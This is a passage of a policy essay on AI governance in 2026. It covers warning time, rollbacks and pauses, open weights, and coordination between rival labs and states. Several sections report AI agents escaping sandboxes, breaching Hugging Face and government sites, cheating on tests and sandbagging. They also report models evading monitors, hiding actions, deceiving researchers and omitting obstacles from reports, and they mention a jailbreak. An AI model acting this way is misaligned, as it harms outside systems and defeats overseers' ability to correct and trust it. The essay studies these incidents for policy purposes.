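The tests that should give warning are less reliable. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In January, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) used the example of a model with a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. By November, METR was using new, harder tasks, on which public models reached up to 27 hours. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the tasks changed, which is part of the difficulty. On ExploitGym, many agents got the right answers by cheating, so their scores could have been a misleading measure of their skill. Models also increasingly suspect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

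Governments also face what UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN guide, calls the "evidence dilemma". They want reliable evidence before they regulate, but the technology may have changed by the time they have enough. Secrecy makes this worse. In late July Forlini still couldn't establish when OpenAI had realised that its models were responsible, and the public learned of the May sighting only from the August report.

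On this evidence, warnings in 2026 came early enough for a company that was watching its own systems and prepared to stop them, but not for a legislature that had to begin by drafting a bill. A government could do better if it already had the power to act and the staff to understand an alert, as Winter and Bullock recommend. Even then it would depend on companies to pass warnings on, and in May and June OpenAI's staff failed to alert their own leaders.

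### The record that would settle it

One break-in can't show how often warnings arrive in time. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes the related point that a single unusual test, with high capability and reduced safeguards, says little about how often agents will behave this way. A better record would give five dates for each incident:

1. when the first sign appeared;
2. when somebody with the authority to act understood it;
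3. when that person decided what to do;
4. when the decision took effect;
5. when the harm began, or would have begun.

The margin is the fifth date minus the fourth. For OpenAI it was about minus eight days, because the agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July and the company stopped the tests on 19 July. If the staff on call had stopped the run on 27 June and OpenAI had fixed the underlying fault before restarting, the margin would have been about plus 14 days.

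Such a record would have to include near misses. When people act on a warning in time, there is usually no accident or news story, so a list of disasters makes warnings look less useful than they are. The record should also include false alarms, because responders who stop a test for nothing every week will start to ignore the alerts. The defenders of muddling through would be right about warning time if margins stayed positive as models improved and companies did not repeat faults they had supposedly fixed. They would be wrong if margins shrank with each generation of models, even if every individual response looked sensible.

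Nobody has this record yet. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), which contains an AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the breach counts as an incident. But the dates that matter most here came from OpenAI's own report. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, and draws on fields such as aviation for ways to share incident information.

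The new state laws on incident reporting could provide some of the dates, depending on what they require companies to report. When OpenAI's team saw the message board in May, the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. A law that covers only serious harm would not have required a report until after the break-in.

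## Whether mistakes can be undone

Getting a warning late does less harm if people can still undo the mistake, as Lindblom assumed they often could. With AI, that depends on the mistake. A developer can withdraw a model from its own service within hours, but nobody can retrieve every copy of a model that others have downloaded.

| What may need undoing | What reversal takes | Who can order it | What remains afterwards |
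|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model, which runs only on computers the developer controls | Switching it off or restoring an earlier version | The developer, or a government with legal power over it | Advice people acted on, code the model wrote, damage it did |
| A model whose weights are public or stolen | Finding and deleting every copy | Nobody, in practice, though a court can order known websites to remove it | A working model, perhaps without its safeguards |
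| A way of working that depends on AI | Another tool, or people who can still do the job | Each organisation for itself | Lost skills and unfinished work |
| A rule or institution | A repeal, a new law or a new order | Whoever has the legal power | Trained staff and company habits, for a while |

### Withdrawing a hosted model

OpenAI quickly reversed an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it finished rolling out the update to ChatGPT on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' reactions that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday, and finished about a day later.

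Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its automated tests and a trial with users looked good. Afterwards, it decided that faults such as deception or a bad personality could block a release. This was a correction in Lindblom's sense, and an easy one for the company, but it could not take back what the flattering version had told people over the weekend.

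The US government ordered the next withdrawal on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an export control directive covering its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including the company's own foreign employees. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

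The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the method uncovered a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but said this order did not meet that standard. It warned that recalling models over such narrow faults would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

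Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions after a review. Anthropic restored Fable the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Customers had been without it for 19 days. Some American organisations had already regained Mythos under a separate approval.

It isn't clear which decision was the mistake. If the jailbreak was serious, the government stopped a dangerous release within hours of issuing its order. If Anthropic was right, the order was the mistake, and officials corrected it in under three weeks. Either way, the mistake could be reversed. But outsiders can't judge from Anthropic's public account whether officials had good grounds for suspending the models or for restoring them.

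### Pausing before release

OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 because of the break-in at Hugging Face and a finding on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that day that the company would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

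OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, right after the break-in, the company halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

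Anthropic insisted in mid-August that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 2 September it had paused some training as well, Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the finding that had helped slow it down. By then the company had confirmed that Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections it had added, including stronger isolation, encrypted saved copies of the model and an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. The pause was short, but OpenAI kept the new monitoring and extended it to customers' use of Astra with tools.

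The repairs did not cover every route out. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after a disclosure on 25 September that OpenAI agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The company said it would probably have to "hit pause" again in future.

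During this second pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October. But Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also describes a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, which had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the faults that affected safeguards in use, but the reviewers had not verified this.

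OpenAI caught another problem before any customer could use the model. On 28 September it said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model's greater persistence made it more useful but had to be weighed against unauthorised behaviour.

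In November OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

| Case | Sign of trouble | Time to action | Main cost | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' doubts, then users' reactions | Three days from full release to the start of the rollback | A withdrawn update | Yes, OpenAI kept the older version |
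| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A reported jailbreak | Same day as the order; officials' earlier delay is unknown | Customers lost Fable for 19 days | No, the government lifted the order |
| OpenAI's summer pause, 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in, then tests of Astra | Some research stopped soon after the break-in; new limits on Astra came on the day of the finding | Two weeks of some training, plus continuing monitoring costs | Training resumed, monitoring stayed |
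| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Misbehaviour in internal tests | Before release | A launch planned for October | That version stayed back, but a successor came out in November |

### Models that nobody can recall

None of these remedies works once a model's weights are public. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but it could not delete the copies on people's own computers.

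OpenAI faced the same problem before publishing an open model in the summer of 2025. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported that Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests because OpenAI could not pull the weights back once they were out. "This one can't be deprecated," wrote Aidan Clark, who led the project, in a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking, judged that even these stayed below its High threshold, and published the model in August.

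The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained why such a delay can be worthwhile. If a decision is permanent and better information is coming, waiting has a value of its own. For illustration, suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of being harmless and bringing 10 units of benefit, and a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous and bringing none. A thorough test would reveal which it is, but the delay would use up 1 unit of the benefit. The expected results are:

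- waiting for the test: 0.8 × (10 − 1) = 7.2
- publishing the weights now, if a dangerous model would do 30 units of harm: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
- hosting the model now, if the developer would withdraw a dangerous one after 2 units of harm: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6

With these numbers, releasing a hosted model and watching it is slightly better than waiting, but publishing the weights is much worse. The advantage of hosting disappears if the developer is slow to notice the danger. If the model did 5 units of harm before the developer withdrew it, hosting it now would score 7.0, and waiting would be better.

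Attackers were using open models by the autumn of 2026. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. A company can close the accounts behind resold access, but it can't switch off an open model on an attacker's computer, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't make that possible.

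The centre also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to strengthen the targets. It also means that releasing the open models attackers had in 2026 was a tolerable mistake, if it was a mistake at all. A model that gave a novice serious help with a biological weapon would be harder to tolerate, because people can't remove their vulnerability to a pathogen the way a company patches a server.

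The permanence of open releases also has benefits. When commercial models refused to help analyse the break-in, Hugging Face could use an open model, which no government order could have taken away.

### Work that depends on AI

The Fable order also showed how losing a model affects organisations that have built it into their work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that export controls could reach any internal tool or agent that automatically sends requests to a restricted model. A company with such tools might have to find each one and check which foreign employees or contractors could use it, even indirectly. In June, most customers could at least switch models because Anthropic's others stayed available. Switching would be harder if a fault affected every leading model at once.

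People may also lose the skills they would need to go back to working without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain part of the fall, but it suggests that a hospital could switch off its AI in a day and need much longer to recover its earlier standard.

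Some dependence is emotional. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it soon restored the old model for paying customers. It kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026.

The developers are becoming dependent on AI as well. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. This may be the only way to monitor so much activity. But if the company then found a fault shared by the defending models and the models they were guarding against, it would have to withdraw part of its defence during the emergency.

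### Safeguards and deployments

Nobody can undo the release of an open model, though anyone with the weights can undo its safeguards by training it to stop refusing harmful requests.

For hosted models, lifting a safeguard and withdrawing a release are both technically easy. OpenAI could end its extra monitoring with a change to its systems, just as it could switch off Astra. But withdrawing a model meets more resistance, because customers notice at once and the developer loses money every day. No customer lost a service when Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause pledge. Whoever imposes a halt must also keep justifying it, while a released model stays in use unless somebody acts. The Fable suspension and OpenAI's two general training pauses all ended within three weeks, although OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold for longer.

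That record doesn't prove that the companies gave in to pressure. A pause for repairs should end when the repairs are done, and OpenAI found and fixed faults before resuming. It matters more whether anyone independent confirmed that the reason for the pause was gone. In September OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. The government decided in Fable's case, but Anthropic said the original letter contained no explanation of the danger.

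A president can revoke an executive order in hours, as Trump did with Biden's, but Congress must pass a new statute to repeal an old one. This slow process makes a good safeguard hard to pass, and then makes good and bad laws alike hard to repeal. Winter and Bullock propose definitions that regulators can update, which would make rules easier to correct but also easier to weaken.

### Whether past repairs carry over

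Defenders of incremental adjustment can point out that people contained most of the known harms and repaired much of the damage. Hugging Face rebuilt its machines. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that OpenAI's agents had accessed no private information, and the Department of Education found no sign of effects on its website or databases, as Condon reported. Companies also seem to be intervening earlier. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update after release, but stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had it.

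This is evidence that developers can learn to reverse their decisions, but people are still discovering what needs repair. Reuters reported that by late October, OpenAI's review had led it to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents. Some of those organisations could not have started repairs earlier because they did not know anything had happened.

A fix also has to reach everyone who needs it. While testing its defences, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a fault in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version, so people waiting for an official update remained unprotected for months.

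The number of survivable incidents is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Even if 100 independent incidents had all ended without a catastrophe, each could still have carried a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, since 100 in a row would then pass safely about 5 per cent of the time (0.97 to the power of 100). The real incidents were not independent, and they involved weaker models than the ones that will follow.

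More capable systems might also prevent developers from undoing mistakes. Withdrawing a hosted model works only if every copy is on a computer the developer controls. Agents have already escaped their sandboxes, taken credentials and copied private data. If a future system copied its own weights to outside computers, the developer would face the same problem as if the weights had been stolen. Encrypting saved copies makes such copying harder, but the developer must also notice the attempt.

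Mistakes may be getting harder to notice. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and that it could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks. Researchers had pushed the model to evade its monitors in these tests, and OpenAI also judged Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. A model that could hide bad behaviour would be safe for as long as it behaved well, but a developer that had wrongly judged it to be well behaved would have less chance of correcting the mistake.

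Developers can keep more of their mistakes reversible by ordering their steps carefully. A company could host a model for several months before publishing its weights, and keep the previous version ready to restore. Its customers could practise working without the model before they ever had to. These precautions take time, and a company is less likely to take them if it expects a rival to publish first.

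## Whether rivals can hold back together

A developer that would like two more months to test a model may skip them if it expects a rival to release first. Its choice depends on how sure it is that the rival will hold back too, and on how much it would gain by racing while the rival waits.

Suppose two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to hold back or race without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the payoff to the player in the left-hand column.

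| Your choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5, depending on the game | 2 |

Both players would rather hold back together (4 each) than race together (2 each). Whether they can manage it depends on what racing alone pays. If it pays 3, and *p* is the chance that the other player holds back, the expected results are:

- holding back: 4*p*
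- racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Holding back is better when *p*, the chance that the other player also holds back, is above two thirds. A player that puts the chance at 60 per cent will race, even though it would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare.

If racing alone yields 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The expected result of racing is 3*p* + 2, which is always more than the 4*p* expected from holding back, so racing is the better choice even for a player who is certain that the other will hold back.

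### Which game people think they are playing

Much of the dispute over restraint in AI is about what a rival gains by racing while others hold back. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that superintelligence built with current methods will kill everyone, including its builders. If so, racing while others hold back gains nothing, and the main task is to convince the other rivals of this. Graylin, who sees no finish line in the race, would also expect the gain to be small.

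In its paper on 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape its rules and norms. That influence raises the payoff for racing and makes being left behind much worse. If the payoff for holding back alone were −6 instead of 0, even a player in a stag hunt would need to be almost 90 per cent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself.

Outsiders can't easily tell which game a player thinks it is in. A player in a stag hunt can honestly offer, "We will stop if they stop," but a player in a prisoner's dilemma can make the same offer without penalty and then race.

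Verification helps in both games. In a stag hunt, each player only needs to see that the other has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors must catch a cheat early enough for the other player to start racing again on level terms. Suppose they manage this two times in three. The average payoff from racing alone then falls from 5 to 3, and the average payoff from holding back alone rises from 0 to about 1.3. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a player does better by holding back if they are more than 40 per cent sure the other will too.

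Inspection also has to be better when the prize is larger. When racing alone is worth 5, inspectors need to catch just over a third of cheats in time to remove the incentive to cheat on a partner. If it were worth 20, they would need to catch about 89 per cent. So people who think a short lead could be decisive are right to demand much better inspection than people who don't.

Real rivals also meet more than once, so if a company cheats, others may refuse to cooperate with it later. That discourages cheating unless one round could settle the contest, which many people fear recursive self-improvement could allow.

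### Judging risk by what competitors do

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning behind the competitor clauses in safety frameworks. They found that reasoning in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that companies and laboratories had published by October 2025.

A company can sometimes justify lowering its safeguards against misuse by pointing to a rival's weaker ones, because a criminal needs only one helpful model. But it has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

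Each of these assessments is difficult. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could not determine whether its own model had crossed a threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. Rivals may also keep some of their safeguards secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which helps, but Williams and colleagues found that no framework explained how its company would make these assessments.

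Whether the total risk stays the same depends on the type of danger. For misuse, it stays the same only if the criminal knows about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. The last condition is unlikely to hold, because two models can have complementary strengths. Accidents such as bad health advice increase with the number of people using poorly protected models. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, a second one like it roughly doubles the risk of an escape, and two escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

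Even companies that judged all this correctly could lower standards together. Williams and colleagues describe this happening suddenly, when the least responsible developer lowers its standards and the others follow, or slowly, when each company accepts an increase in risk that seems small. If ten such decisions each raised the total risk by 5 per cent, together they would raise it by about 63 per cent.

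In theory, a competitor clause could support restraint, because the threat to follow a defector gives every company a reason not to defect. But the threat works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing. Suppose five companies have such clauses, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that a rival has weakened its safeguards. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41 per cent, and if it weakened its own safeguards in response, the other four would have a real reason to follow.

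Regulators in older industries don't accept this reasoning. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax a safety rule because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### The proposed standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an organisation that could make rivals' behaviour easier to see. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown if reviewers found major risks. Amodei wanted a stricter body, a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

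Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. Within days the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. Then the agreement broke down. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg had advised Trump against a standards body. The executive order that would have created one stalled.

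Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead with a standards body without the government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored it.

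李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that the founders had not decided whether the body would test models itself or leave testing to CAISI, the federal testing centre. They did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. Some people in the industry feared the body would become a barrier to such competitors.

That gap is awkward because a company outside the arrangement is best placed to race while the members wait. The members would learn more about one another, which is useful if they are in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they also need a penalty. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), saying that outside testers can find faults but can't change how companies behave unless someone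 makes the companies fix those faults.

### Whether companies may lawfully agree

The antitrust risk of a joint pause depends on how a court would classify it. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they usually skip that step and condemn agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

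Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophic risk to people outside the industry. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

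The legal risk of a joint pause depends on its design. Under a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, there would be little legal risk. If they all signed a contract to pause, a court might automatically find it unlawful. Separate contracts between each company and a common auditor would be easier to defend. The commitments, notification, inspection and penalties that make a pause work are also good evidence of an unlawful agreement.

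On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them, claiming that the executives' public endorsements of a slowdown amounted to an illegal deal that made subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies decided how to make it safe.

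Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The companies later sought a broad exemption from Congress and regulators, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption broad enough to cover a pause could also cover ordinary collusion. As a narrower remedy, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could say which safety arrangements they would weigh on their merits. By June they had opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors.

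A law that required everyone to slow down would mostly avoid the antitrust problem, and a penalty for breaking it would also reduce the incentive to race. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of more than 2 units for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the other player did.

Congress received its first bill of this kind in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a bipartisan draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let CAISI require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to take effect. An American law would also leave the rivalry with China unchanged.

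### Conditional offers to pause

Three leading developers, or their heads, have conditionally supported a pause, and Anthropic gave the most detail. In an essay that Felstead quotes, it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". It wanted several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. They would have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

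In practice, that condition requires at least one leading Chinese developer to stop and let outsiders confirm it. Hassabis's proposal would require less of China at first, because an American-led body could begin with American companies. According to Stan, Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for national and international standards. Such standards would bind Chinese developers only if China accepted them, and a general call for standards doesn't specify what those developers would have to give up.

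A three-month pause might not need China's cooperation, given the lead Amodei thinks American companies have, but a pause of several years would.

Anthropic's offer has also been harder to interpret since November, when Amodei wrote in an essay that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". He could think the conditions will never be met and still intend to honour the offer if they were. But calling a pause undesirable suggests that he would not work very hard to bring those conditions about. He also wanted the United States to seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls, which Chinese officials may see as a form of racing.

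### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

The US and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. The proposal did not include chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

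Trump and Xi Jinping accepted the alert system when they met in Washington later that month. But their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

On 10 November, before another meeting between the presidents in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue included no commitment to slow development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff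 the alert channel or what would follow an alert.

Chinese statements have been cooperative in tone but have given few specifics. In China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua called the September consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive". Chinese institutions have made some of the same promises as Western ones. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and the Shanghai AI Lab had published a safety framework by October 2025. These statements and promises don't show whether a Chinese developer would stop if an American one did.

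An alert channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding, though it doesn't change what either side would gain by racing. If runaway agents from an American company attacked a Chinese network, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless Washington explained it quickly. The channel would also give officials practice in admitting faults to a rival, which any later inspection would require. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that mistrust is still the main obstacle, but cites experts who see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

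### What inspectors could check

Verification is easier for some promises than for others.

| Promise | What an inspector could examine | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| No new large training run | Power use and chip activity at known data centres | Hidden or rented computers; progress through later stages of training |
| A cap on computing power for research | Records of how the company uses its chips | Mislabelled work; better methods that need less computing power |
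| A wait before a new model helps with research | Internal logs and staff interviews | Informal use that nobody records |
| Safeguards as good as a rival's | Independent tests of both models | Models that behave better when they suspect a test |

Much of this is already possible within a willing company. For example, METR's staff at Anthropic could probably tell whether the company was keeping its 14-day wait.

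For states, the first difficulty is finding each other's computers. The largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide completely. But the US government has trouble tracking even the chips that American companies sell. Hashim and colleagues report that at hearings in early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion. An inspector who doesn't know how many chips a country has can't rule out a secret data centre.

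The second difficulty is secrecy. An inspector with enough access to confirm that a laboratory has stopped might also learn how its best models work, or what its country's armed forces use them for. Musk has suggested that American companies and three or four leading Chinese ones test each other's models before release. This would expose fewer secrets than a full inspection, but testing a finished model doesn't show what its developer is training next.

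The two governments therefore seem able to verify a short halt in the largest training runs reliably, if both want to. A long limit on AI research would be much harder to verify, because the work can continue on fewer chips and the reward for cheating grows as those who comply fall behind.

### What rivals have given up together

AI companies often make joint promises, but joint restraint that requires sacrifice is much rarer. Twenty companies promised at Seoul to stop if they could not contain a severe risk, six signed the White House accord, and the heads of the leading companies endorsed a slower pace within a day of each other. But when tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023 to ask every developer to pause large training runs for six months, no developer paused.

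Some cases come close:

- OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in the second half of 2026, at real cost. But each acted on its own problems, and neither made its pause depend on the other's.
- European and American state laws put several rivals under the same duties at once. These duties cost money, but so far they have done little to limit how fast anyone develops AI.
- In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is worth having, but it included no inspections, and probably neither side had wanted to give up that control.

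A first clear case of joint restraint would need at least two rivals near the frontier to give up something outsiders can measure, such as eight weeks of training, partly because the other was doing the same. Someone independent would have to confirm it. The restraint would also have to last through a moment when one of them would gain by breaking it, for example when a competitor outside the arrangement released a stronger model.

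Anthropic's 14-day waiting period offers the easiest opportunity. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it too, and evaluators inside all three companies confirmed that they kept to it, each company would be making a small but real sacrifice. Without a law or an exemption, each would have to decide separately and could reverse its decision without breaking an agreement. A similar wait by one American and one Chinese developer, with inspectors from both countries, would be much stronger evidence that rivals can hold back together.
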